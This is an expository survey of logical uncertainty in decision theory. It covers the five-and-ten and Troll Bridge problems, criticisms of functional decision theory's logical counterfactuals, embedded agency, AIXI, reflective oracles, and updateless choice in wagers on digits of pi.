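Logical uncertainty seems to offer an easier solution. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output can give each possible output a positive credence and calculate the expected payoff conditional on each, so it never has to suppose anything it knows to be impossible. In the game against the twin, the agent has credence 1 that the twin cooperates, given that its own program outputs "cooperate", so it cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this evidential version of their theory in a footnote, but set it aside because they had no formal definition of conditional probabilities that works for false logical sentences.

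The solution is fragile if the agent can predict itself. Suppose it is nearly sure that it will take the $5 and gives taking the $10 a credence of 0.0001. If 0.00008 of that goes to taking the $10 bill and finding it worth $10, and 0.00002 to taking it and finding it worth nothing, the expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is $8, and the agent takes it. If the two numbers are swapped, the expected payoff is $2, and the agent takes the $5. A shift of 0.00006 in its credences, too small to matter in almost any bet, reverses the decision. In the second case, the agent also correctly predicts that it will take the $5, so it never gets the experience that would correct its mistake about the $10.

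If the credence falls to zero, the conditional expectation is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares, citing a point Wolfgang Spohn made in 1977, note that an evidential agent who is certain from the start that she will take both boxes will take both, whatever she knows about the predictor.

A positive credence does not guarantee a sensible estimate either. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is confident it always takes the left path and that could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, and other bad things will probably follow. This conditional probability is correct, but it is a poor reason for going left.

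The usual remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. But an action may have different consequences when it is taken unpredictably than when it is the agent's normal behavior. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would forgive a one-off, but she wouldn't get the job if stealing were her policy.

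The Troll Bridge puzzle shows that Löb's theorem can cause trouble even for an agent that is uncertain about its action. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. An agent that trusts PA's proofs would then stay put. So if it crosses anyway, PA's proofs must contradict each other, which means PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent therefore never crosses, although the bridge is safe if PA is consistent.

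*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* discusses two ways out. One is to let the agent's conditional beliefs depart from what it has proved, which seems to need a justification for departing from logic in this case and not in others. The other is to give the agent counterfactuals that are separate from its conditional probabilities. That would work, but it again requires an account of what those counterfactuals should be. (Agents built on learned credences, such as a logical inductor's, face related difficulties.)

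### Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026), argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that there is no such account to find. The title refers to the fable in which mice agree to hang a bell on the cat but have no way of doing it. Yudkowsky and Soares had described the difficulty of reasoning about impossible outputs as "technical rather than philosophical". Taylor first argues that it is at least partly philosophical, and then that the problem is not well posed.

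She works in a background theory, such as PA, that is consistent and proves the correct output of every program that halts. A computational logical counterfactual supposes something false about what a program does, such as that it returns 1 when it really returns 0, or supposes something that obviously implies such a falsehood. She argues that functional decision theory needs these counterfactuals and that they do not exist, so the theory is ill-defined and nobody can adequately formalize it. She limits this conclusion to the formula in the 2017 paper and exempts related theories, including the evidential version that conditions on the program's output.

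A simple sum shows why one might doubt that questions about such suppositions have answers. Suppose 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. What would 6288 + 1049 be? If it is still 7337, then adding 1 to a number no longer always makes the sum larger by 1. If it is 7338, that rule holds, but then 6288 + 1047 should be 7336, and continuing downward gives 6288 + 0 = 6289. At least one truth of arithmetic has to be given up, and arithmetic does not determine which. One can test a physical cause by experiment, but no experiment can make a working program give a different output on the same input.

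The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had made more specific criticisms after refereeing a version of the 2017 paper for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept everything that follows, including the contradiction. If the agent reasoned this way, then supposing that it takes both boxes would lead it to conclude that the closed box is empty and also contains a million dollars. If it reasons differently, it presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while doubting one of their consequences, so its credences no longer obey the probability axioms. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that their theory is also covered by a theorem of James Joyce's that derives expected-utility maximization from simpler principles, but the theorem assumes that credences stay coherent under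 supposition.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes its program gives a different output in one problem should hold fixed the program's outputs in other problems. He imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but who has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. The man values existing, even miserably, so under the theory he should have children. But the formula gives no verdict until someone decides whether the graph should have an arrow from the man's decision to his father's.

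### Replies

Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated part of the objection. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that supposition may well be contradictory. They add that an agent needs only a small class of logical counterfactuals, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's program gave another output, and that people handle such questions fairly well.

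The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who supposes that an open conjecture is false doesn't know that the supposition is impossible, and once she has a proof of the conjecture, she stops treating its falsehood as possible. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect their agent to be almost certain that it will take one box while it imagines taking two. Mathematical practice therefore supports conditioning on what one doesn't yet know, but not obviously on suppositions that one can already refute.

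Another reply is that the agent should set aside some of what it knows and then suppose something consistent with the rest. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, sought a philosophical foundation for logical counterfactuals. One suggestion in the discussion of *clarifying logical counterfactuals* is to erase information until more than one output is possible. Schwarz similarly suggests that the agent could suppose it is the kind of agent that cooperates, which is an ordinary possibility. In the game against the twin, the agent would forget which program it runs but remember that the twin runs the same one. The twins could then both be cooperators or both be defectors, and neither case is contradictory.

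*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, a parable from November 2026, illustrates why leaving something out of a simulation can help. A robot promises to deliver pizza by the shortest route but takes an hour, and the customer sues. The customer simulates the pizza's flight with a different starting velocity and shows that it could have arrived in 15 minutes. The robot objects that a more realistic simulation would include the robot itself, whose programming allows only the route it took. The judge accepts the customer's simulation, which is the kind delivery robots also use to plan. The complete simulation is useless for planning because the robot's choice is no longer an input.

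This seems the right answer for a single agent choosing a route or a $10 bill. It is harder to apply when the world also contains a copy of the agent. If the agent removes only its own decision, its twin's program still has a fixed output, and defecting looks better again. The agent has to remove the twin's decision too, and perhaps part of the predictor's reasoning. To know what to remove, it needs to know what else depends on its program's output, which is what the graph was supposed to show.

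In 2026, defenders of functional decision theory also tried to define the graph directly. One approach uses the agent's credences about mathematics from before it worked out the answers. Statisticians infer causal arrows partly from which variables become independent once others are known, and the agent could treat logical facts the same way. Suppose the agent expects its action and its twin's to match before it knows anything about its program's output. Once it learns the output, learning the twin's action tells it nothing more about its own. That pattern fits a graph with arrows from the output to both actions.

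The same credences also fit a graph in which an arrow leads from the agent's action to the program's output, and another from there to the twin's action. The two graphs imply different outcomes if the action changed, so credences about these three variables alone can't show which graph is right. A larger set of variables might rule one out. The agent also needs a way to return to its earlier ignorance. It could use a logical inductor's prices from an earlier day, but the result might depend on which day it picks. For now, one step of the construction relies on a person's intuition.

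The other 2026 approach doesn't use logical counterfactuals. The agent looks for a correspondence between its own input-output behavior and another system's. It tests the correspondence by ordinary means, such as reading code or checking examples, so it doesn't need a general theory of when two algorithms are the same. For example, a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer, displaying −4 for 2 + 2, matches an ordinary one once its outputs are translated. If the correspondence holds and the agent can benefit from it, the agent picks the pattern of behavior that does best given the match. Otherwise it follows causal decision theory. The agent cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma because it finds a match, but smokes in the smoking lesion problem because it finds none between its decision and the lesion.

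This approach gives sensible results in the standard cases and specifies what evidence an agent should look for, which the 2017 formula did not. Finding the correspondences still takes a good deal of judgment, because nobody has specified a procedure for it. The agent also still compares several patterns of behavior, although a deterministic agent will follow only one of them. In the five-and-ten problem there is no copy to match, so the approach falls back on a causal model in which each bill is worth its face value. That model gives the right answer because whoever wrote it treated the agent's choice as a free input.

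*Contaminated Worlds Theory* accepts that functional decision theory has no axiomatic system yet, but speculates that the theory's scope may be narrow enough to allow one. Taylor concludes that nobody can formalize the theory, but the failure of attempts so far is not enough to establish this. Consistent axioms would not fully answer her either, because the father's choice could depend on the son's under one consistent set and not under another, and we would still need a reason to prefer one set.

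## The view that it follows from being part of the world

The five-and-ten problem is hard only for the agent, because its own choice is one of the facts it must reason about. Some researchers think logical uncertainty also arises because every real reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theories of rationality instead describe a reasoner outside the world.

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant make this case with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may not know which game it is, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would do, so all his uncertainty is empirical. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she reasons about. An exact model of her world would have to include an exact model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is and leave no room for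 anything else. Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of complete hypotheses and discards the ones that observations contradict, but Emmy can't store even one complete hypothesis about her world.

She might still know the true laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, since these could be short enough to write down. But her thoughts are events in the world, so she can't simulate all of it as fast as it happens. If simulating one second takes her an hour, she will finish simulating tomorrow in about ten years. Some questions have shortcuts, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses without tracking every atom, but others have none. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road differently, so no definite map can be accurate, however fast the mapmaker thinks.

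### Two ways of arranging the problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2014 agenda divides the theory of reliable agents into four topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about smarter successors. Soares and Fallenstein think world-models and decision theory both depend on logical uncertainty. They argue that without a theory of logical uncertainty, nobody can properly state the problem of learning about a world one is part of, or explain how an agent should reason about actions it won't take.

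*Embedded Agency* also has four topics, but it includes logical uncertainty under "embedded world-models" rather than as its own topic. The same heading covers questions such as how to combine models at different levels of detail and how to reason when there may be several copies of oneself. Decision theory remains a separate topic, and reasoning about successors becomes part of "robust delegation". The new fourth topic is how to keep an agent's parts from working against the whole.

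The 2014 arrangement orders the theories by dependence. Logical uncertainty comes first because the other theories use it, and researchers can study it through sentences of arithmetic without mentioning an agent's place in the world. The later arrangement is based on the problem's cause, which is that Emmy is smaller than her world. The two are compatible because a problem can arise from an agent's place in the world even if researchers can study it separately and need the results before they develop the other theories.

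The arrangements do suggest doing the work in different orders. If logical uncertainty is a separate tool, researchers can develop it for arithmetic and apply it to agents later. If it is a symptom of being embedded, a theory built for an outside observer might not apply to embedded agents. Logical induction is some evidence for the first approach, since it came from work on arithmetic and can also handle sentences about its own prices. The headings are limited evidence, though, because Demski and Garrabrant say that their four topics are all parts of one problem.

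Soares and Fallenstein had already made the same claim in 2014, writing that reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner is "inherently" reasoning under logical uncertainty. The two documents illustrate the connection with a problem about learning and a problem about trust.

### Learning about a world that computes the learner

In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the learner considers every world that a program could generate, but it is not part of any of them. Soares and Fallenstein ask for a similar theory for learners that are computed by their own environment, a problem called naturalized induction. Only worlds that contain the learner should count as possible, but in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had no definition of that set of worlds and no way to assign probabilities within it.

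The learner faces logical uncertainty as soon as it asks whether a given world contains it. For example, a universe might run some unrelated program M and create the learner only if M halts. The learner could know all of this universe's laws and still not know whether it could be living there, and no program can answer that question for every M.

Apart from deduction, the learner has to work out which physical events are its own observations. It knows itself through its observations and thoughts, while a physical theory describes particles or bits. Demski and Garrabrant mention a proposal to keep three kinds of belief: what the agent knows about itself by introspection, what the universe is like, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects them. They are unsure that this is the right structure, and remark that we don't imagine babies learning this way.

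### Trusting a smarter successor

A programmer may be confident that her chess program will beat her without being able to predict its moves. If she could always predict them, she could play as well as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that improves itself or builds a smarter successor must therefore trust the result without checking every decision in advance. People do this on a small scale when they plan a driving route through a new city and leave the details to their future selves.

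Since the agent may have the successor's full code, its uncertainty about what the successor will do is partly logical. A logically omniscient agent would not have this problem. If it knew that its successor would always choose the best action, it would also know which action that was.

Trust is difficult to justify by proof. Suppose that an agent and its successor both reason in PA, and that the successor adopts a plan only after proving it safe. To show that every plan its successor adopts will be safe, the agent needs to prove, for each plan, that "if PA proves that this plan is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a statement only when it also proves that the plan is safe. The agent can therefore vouch for a plan only if it could have proved the plan safe itself, which is the work it wanted to delegate. An agent with stronger axioms than PA can vouch for PA, but then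 each generation must reason from weaker axioms than the one before.

Trusting without justification causes a different problem. An agent may put off a task because it trusts its future self to do it. If it reasons the same way every day, the task never gets done.

In 2019, *Embedded Agency* reported solutions only for limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome. Logical inductors avoid part of the difficulty because they learn to trust their own later prices without calculating them, but this trust covers only beliefs, not choices. The problem also arises for agents that aren't embedded. Someone who follows the advice of a stronger chess program has to trust reasoning she can't reproduce, even though neither she nor the program is part of the position they are reasoning about.

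### Separating the two causes

Emmy differs from Alexei in two ways: she is inside her world, and her computation is limited. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suggest that studying perfect reasoners that are part of their world could show which difficulties come from which. There are then four cases to compare:

| | Separate from its world | Part of its world |
|---|---|---|
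| **Bounded** | A chess program cannot tell who wins from a position it knows completely. | A person or a robot cannot work out most of what its beliefs imply. |
| **Unbounded** | AIXI knows what each of its hypotheses predicts. | An agent with a reflective oracle knows the exact chances of what other such agents will do. |

The chess program has a complete model of its world. A position takes up a few dozen bytes and the rules a few pages of code, so the program is much larger than the world it reasons about, and nothing on the board depends on how the program works. The program is still uncertain whether the position is a win, because working that out would take far too many steps. Logical uncertainty therefore depends on how much work it takes to derive the consequences of a model, and an agent can have it without being embedded in its world or smaller than it. Conversely, a small agent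 surrounded by a billion identical clocks could predict all of them.

A defender of the view could reply that the chess program's time is limited only because it runs on a physical computer. Wyeth (2025) observes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that any agent in a computationally bounded universe must itself be bounded. This explains well why real agents have limits. But if Alexei had only ten seconds to think before each button press, he too would be unsure which buttons win, even though he is outside the game.

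### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical version of Alexei. Its hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and produce its observations and rewards. A program of n bits has a weight of 2^−n, so a program 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen. It then works out how each remaining program would respond to every possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest weighted average reward. No computer could do this, partly because of the halting problem. AIXI is uncertain which program it is interacting with, but not about what any of the programs would do.

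AIXI has a different weakness because all its hypotheses are computable but AIXI itself is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015) points out that AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI. It fails here because the truth is not among its hypotheses, rather than because it fails to see what its beliefs imply.

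Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct repair: applying Solomonoff's method to the agent's own actions as well as its observations. They consider a world that repeats each action back to the agent. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the repaired agent never learns this rule, though nobody knows whether it would ever choose such a sequence. With a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1, the agent does learn deterministic worlds of this type.

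### Reflective oracles

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and that each has the other's code. If the first player were going to choose heads, the second would predict that and choose tails, but the first would predict this and choose tails too. No pair of choices is possible if both players predict accurately and play to win. If each player tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

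An agent separate from the world can be in the same position, so this doesn't show that being part of the world creates logical uncertainty by itself, regardless of computing power. The program D described earlier prints whatever makes the agent's prediction most wrong. It defeats any agent that is itself a program, including one whose only connection with D is a bet on its output. Matching pennies puts something like D into the agent's surroundings, where the agent can't ignore it.

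In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle that decides which ordinary programs halt would not help the players, because it couldn't predict programs that consult it. A reflective oracle can predict such programs. It takes a program M, which may use the same oracle, and a number p, and indicates whether the probability that M outputs 1 is above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

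The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, M always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers no, M always outputs 1, so that answer is also wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and both answers are allowed.

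Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist, and that agents who use one to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. Each knows the exact probability that the other will choose heads, and thinking longer would not improve her prediction, just as it would not help her predict the toss of a fair coin.

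These agents can also learn. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the "grain of truth" problem, which is to find a broad set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Each player's initial beliefs can then give the other players' actual strategies a positive probability. For years, most results were impossibility theorems. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct such a set, which contains every computable strategy. Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

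#### A predictor among its own hypotheses

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the same idea to pure prediction. Solomonoff's predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it combines. Giving the predictor and the hypotheses an ordinary oracle makes both more powerful, but the predictor is still harder to compute. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is itself one of the hypotheses.

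Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and that the other bits follow no computable rule. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane used the predictions of Solomonoff's method to choose the other bits so that the method never came to assign consistently high probability to the repeats. The sequence depends on the predictions, much as the builders' actions depend on the map.

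Kusum shows that the reflective predictor does learn the rule. Consider a hypothesis that predicts the repeats with certainty and copies the predictor everywhere else. The predictor is in its own class, so this hybrid is too. If describing the hybrid takes K bits, the predictor gives any sequence at least 2^−K times the probability that the hybrid gives it, up to a constant factor. If p is the probability the predictor gives to the correct bit at each repeat, the sum of log2(1/p) over all the repeats is therefore at most K plus a constant. If K is 20 and we ignore the constant, the predictor can give a repeat a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, and a probability of 0.9 or less at most 131 times.

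Like coherent credences about arithmetic, reflective oracles are at best limit-computable. If a program might run forever, the oracle assigns the probability of that happening to the program's possible outputs, so its answers don't show whether the program halts. An agent with a reflective oracle could therefore still be unsure about some arithmetic, but so could an agent that has the same oracle and is separate from the world.

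### What embeddedness adds

Embeddedness is not necessary for logical uncertainty, as the chess program shows. The reflective agents show that it isn't sufficient either, if being embedded only means being made of the same sort of computation as the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant also count being smaller than the environment among the features of an embedded agent, so their embedded agents can't work out everything their beliefs imply about a complicated world. But the limit on computation then makes these agents uncertain, as it does the chess program.

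Embeddedness does change what an agent is uncertain about. Besides facts like a remote digit of pi, which is the same whatever anyone believes, an embedded agent also has to predict its own actions and how people and machines will respond to them. Those predictions can affect whether they come true.

Being part of the world also brings problems that unlimited computation would not solve. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its circuits and make it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

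Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions. With a suitable oracle, such an agent draws every conclusion its evidence supports, but it still doesn't know which universe it is in or which policy it is following. It treats its own choices as evidence about both, so it can cooperate with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma without logical counterfactuals.

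However, the agent may also believe that departing from its usual behavior would be a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then sticks to that behavior and never finds out whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy look best. In Wyeth's example, an agent that swims very well wants to get to another island. If it isn't sure that it will choose to swim once it is in the water, it may stay on the shore. More computing power would not help, because the agent is unsure what it will do, not what its beliefs imply.

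## Is uncertainty about mathematics different in kind from uncertainty about the world?

Logical uncertainty could be ordinary ignorance with an unusual cause, in which case a good theory of learning should cover digits of pi along with coins and the weather, or it could be a special kind of ignorance that needs its own foundations. Logical induction assigns probabilities to unproved sentences much as a forecaster assigns a probability to rain tomorrow, whereas researchers looking for logical counterfactuals assume that mathematics raises problems that forecasting rain does not.

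### Losing to someone who has done the sum

Suppose a carpenter has measured the two shorter sides of a right triangle, at 696 and 697 millimeters, but has not calculated the third. She gives even odds that it is longer than 980 millimeters. A bookmaker who has done the calculation knows that it is 985, so he buys a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 if the side is longer than 980, and he makes 50 cents. He would have made the same profit if he had secretly measured the third side instead.

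Pettigrew's defense of Hacking excuses the carpenter in both cases, because only a better-informed person could have foreseen the loss.

The carpenter can also learn from both losses in the same way. If one bookmaker keeps winning, she can infer that he knows something and stop dealing with him, whether he uses a ruler or Pythagoras's theorem. Logical induction guarantees this kind of learning, since no efficient trader can keep winning against it forever at limited risk. In the classical theory, logic alone requires her to refuse certain bets before she has lost anything. People who see no difference in kind can treat this refusal as a strong belief that she happened to start with.

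The two kinds of ignorance are also easy to convert into each other. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 post on the online forum LessWrong, one reader imagines a safe that opens for anyone who can solve a certain mathematical problem. Someone who can't solve it doesn't know an ordinary physical fact, what the safe contains, but she could learn it only by doing more mathematics. The same event can also be a matter of physical uncertainty for one person and mathematical uncertainty for another. In a deterministic world, someone who knew the physical laws and the exact starting conditions of a coin toss would only need to calculate the result.

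These arguments make a good case that one method of learning can handle uncertainty about both mathematics and the world. But they concern bets that get settled, and once a bettor knows the result, she can forget about the outcome that didn't happen.

### What no observation is needed to remove

One argument for a difference is that a possibility considered in mathematics can be logically inconsistent. If a coin landed tails, one can still describe, in full detail and without contradiction, a world in which it landed heads. But the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and no consistent description of a world makes it 7, so reasoning alone can rule out 7.

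This matters little to an agent who drops each possibility when she rules it out. Hacking's bettor, for example, gives weight to impossible worlds only until she deduces that they are impossible.

The distinction matters much more to an updateless agent, who follows the policy that looked best before she learned a given fact. She keeps giving weight to possibilities after ruling them out. If she ruled one out by calculation, she is giving weight to a world she knows is contradictory.

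### The logical coin

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, uses a wager to test whether the two kinds of uncertainty differ. In the original version, a stranger who predicts people accurately tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts she would have paid on tails. Nesov replaces the toss with a mathematical fact, which he calls a logical coin. If the 10,000th digit of pi is even, the stranger asks for $100. If it is odd, he pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been even.

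| Policy | Value before the digit is known | Value once she has computed that it is even |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

The table would be the same for an ordinary coin that landed tails. In both versions, an updateless agent pays and an agent who acts on everything she knows refuses.

The updateless agent can coherently explain why she pays $100 when the bet uses an ordinary coin. Heads was a real possibility when she would have chosen her policy, and the policy does well on average over the two outcomes. But if the bet uses the digit, she pays for the sake of a world that contradicts arithmetic.

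Nesov points out that the analogy becomes exact if the stranger picks the decimal place at random. About half of all digits are odd, so someone who always pays earns about $4,950 per offer on average. But this changes the problem, as does the theory of optimal estimators, in which a credence is judged by its performance over many digits. The hard case is an agent who cares only about this offer and this digit.

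#### What the stranger has to predict

The wager may not be well defined, because when the digit is odd, the stranger has to work out what the agent would do if the same digit were even. Nesov considers the next digit, which is 5, and an agent whose program is "if the digit is odd, hand over $100". This program would never cost her anything, since the stranger asks for money only when the digit is even. But if the stranger simply ran it, the agent would look like someone who pays. Nesov's stranger therefore edits the program first, replacing the calculation of whether the digit is odd with the answer "no". The edited program keeps the money, so the stranger gives her nothing.

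One reader asked what the stranger should do if the wager were about the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, since he would then need to know how the agent would act if 0 were odd. The reader concluded that such questions have no objective answer, because the result depends on how the stranger chooses to edit the program. Nesov replied that the two cases differ in degree, because knowledge of a remote digit affects little else and is therefore easy to find and change, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything.

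Martín Soto's draft report *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023) explains why it is hard to predict what an agent would do if even a remote digit were different. For a coin toss, a predictor can feed the agent's program a false report of the result. If he does the same for a digit, she may compute the digit and notice the error. He would then have to falsify that computation too, and nobody has a principled way to identify which part of a program computes a given fact. A logical inductor, for example, has many traders, some of which might compute the digit by obscure or encrypted methods. A predictor who altered only the methods he recognized would reward or punish agents for how they calculate, regardless of what they choose.

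He can avoid all this by predicting earlier. Suppose that at first nobody can compute the digit, and he estimates the probability that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to be even. Later, everyone can compute it. If it is even, he asks for $100, and if it is odd, he pays $10,000 with the probability he estimated. He doesn't have to edit anything or imagine an impossible world. He only needs to have made his estimate before he knew the digit, just as he once didn't know the result of the toss. This makes the wager well defined, but it doesn't settle whether an agent who has computed the digit should pay.

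### An argument from building a successor

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that she should. Suppose an AI that can't compute the digit has to write a program that will face the wager. The program will be able to compute the digit, and the AI will receive the program's winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays if asked. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI that gives each parity a credence of one half should accept.

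If an agent should always do what it would have programmed a successor to do, the AI should also pay when it faces the wager itself, even if the digit is already as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would need a permanent "logical prior", a set of credences about mathematics that keeps guiding its policies no matter how much it later proves. The post calls this startling, since the AI might have to accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

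The argument shows that an agent who refuses to pay after computing the digit would have committed to paying beforehand if she could. It doesn't show that refusing is a mistake when she has made no such commitment. That depends on whether the choice she would have made before knowing the digit should still guide her, and people disagree about this for ordinary coins too.

### Paperclips and staples

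Wei Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, turns the wager into a negotiation. One AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. A powerful being computed the millionth digit of pi and gave one of them control of a universe:

| Digit | Who gets control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd (the actual case) | Paperclip maker | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |
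| Even | Staple maker | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

The staple maker asks the paperclip maker to hand over control. It argues that, before either knew the digit, both would have agreed that whoever got control would give it to the other. That deal gives the paperclip maker an even chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of an even chance of 10^10. But now that the digit is known to be odd, honoring the deal means making no paperclips.

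One participant in the discussion first argued that the paperclip maker should keep control. He said that an agent who observes a coin learns which of two worlds it is in, and the other world may still count, but an agent who does a calculation learns that the other world does not exist, so nothing there can be worth a sacrifice. He later decided that he was confused, because on this reasoning, learning the digit worsens the paperclip maker's prospects whatever the digit is. Before learning it, the paperclip maker could expect 5 × 10^19 paperclips. Afterward, it gets 10^10 if it has control and none if it doesn't.

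This doesn't contradict Good's theorem that nobody should expect free information to make her decisions worse, because the theorem assumes that other people's behavior doesn't depend on how she will use the information. That assumption fails here, but it would fail in the same way if the being had tossed a coin, so the harm from learning isn't evidence that mathematics is special.

Wei Dai also gives a more practical case, in which two people are building an AI together and have to agree on its goals. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, while they don't know how efficiently the AI could achieve them. Or they could let the AI work out a bargain later, when it knows more about what is feasible. If they wait, they have to decide whether the AI should bargain with its full knowledge or as if it knew no more than they do.

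### Attempts to build the agent

An agent can't solve the problem just by refusing to learn mathematics. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an agent that should pay in the wager but should still compute the same digit if someone offers a plain bet on it. The post's method gives weight to several theories that may be inconsistent, such as PA with the axiom that the billionth digit of pi is even and PA with the axiom that it is odd. Only one of these two is consistent. The method draws random proofs from the theories, favoring short ones, and estimates an option's payoff from the proofs that reach a conclusion about it. The agent uses these estimates to choose a program to run instead of an immediate answer, so it can choose one that computes the digit when that helps.

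An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the method depends on sensible conclusions having shorter proofs than absurd ones. The five-and-ten problem gives some reason to doubt this, because in a complicated enough world the spurious proof is shorter.

Logical induction provided better credences but did not remove the difficulty. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that knows the value of a bit and a more powerful predictor that doesn't. The agent can take $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0. An agent that acts on its latest credences has no reason to take the $5 when the bit is 0, so it misses the reward when the bit is 1.

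Another failed attempt suggests where a real difference might lie. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that made an agent updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations. PA neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, so one consistent theory can add that statement to PA and another can add its negation. An agent can weigh these two theories much as it weighs heads and tails. No such pair exists for a digit of pi, because every consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic proves the same value. So if there is a difference in kind, uncertainty about some mathematical questions is still the same kind as uncertainty about a coin flip.

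Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) offers a practical compromise in which the agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its prices to choose a policy for using the prices from a much longer run. If the brief run leaves the probability that the digit is even at one half, the agent can choose to pay in the wager and to compute the digit before a plain bet. Demski doubted that this would give the insight one would want from a real solution. In particular, someone still has to decide how long the first run should be.

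### What remained after Soto's work with Demski

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) draws on his work with Demski on logically updateless choice to describe a trade-off. Learning a fact helps an agent when the fact is useful, but an agent that lets its actions depend on the fact can lose the benefits of having a fixed policy. He thinks this trade-off is fundamental, and that every theory of this type has a "free parameter", which is the choice of facts to update on.

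Soto argued that an agent that learns everything before deciding which facts to use has already lost the benefits of a fixed policy if that decision depends on everything it has learned. If the decision doesn't, the agent is updateless about the facts it ignores. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn a fact and react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self must still decide in advance which actions may depend on which facts, and may decide badly.

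The game of chicken shows how badly avoiding information can turn out. Two drivers head toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who works out that her opponent will never swerve has to swerve herself, so she may prefer to commit to driving straight before thinking about him at all. If both reason this way, they crash. Each avoided learning what the other's reasoning would lead to, which can be a purely logical fact if the drivers are programs that have each other's code.

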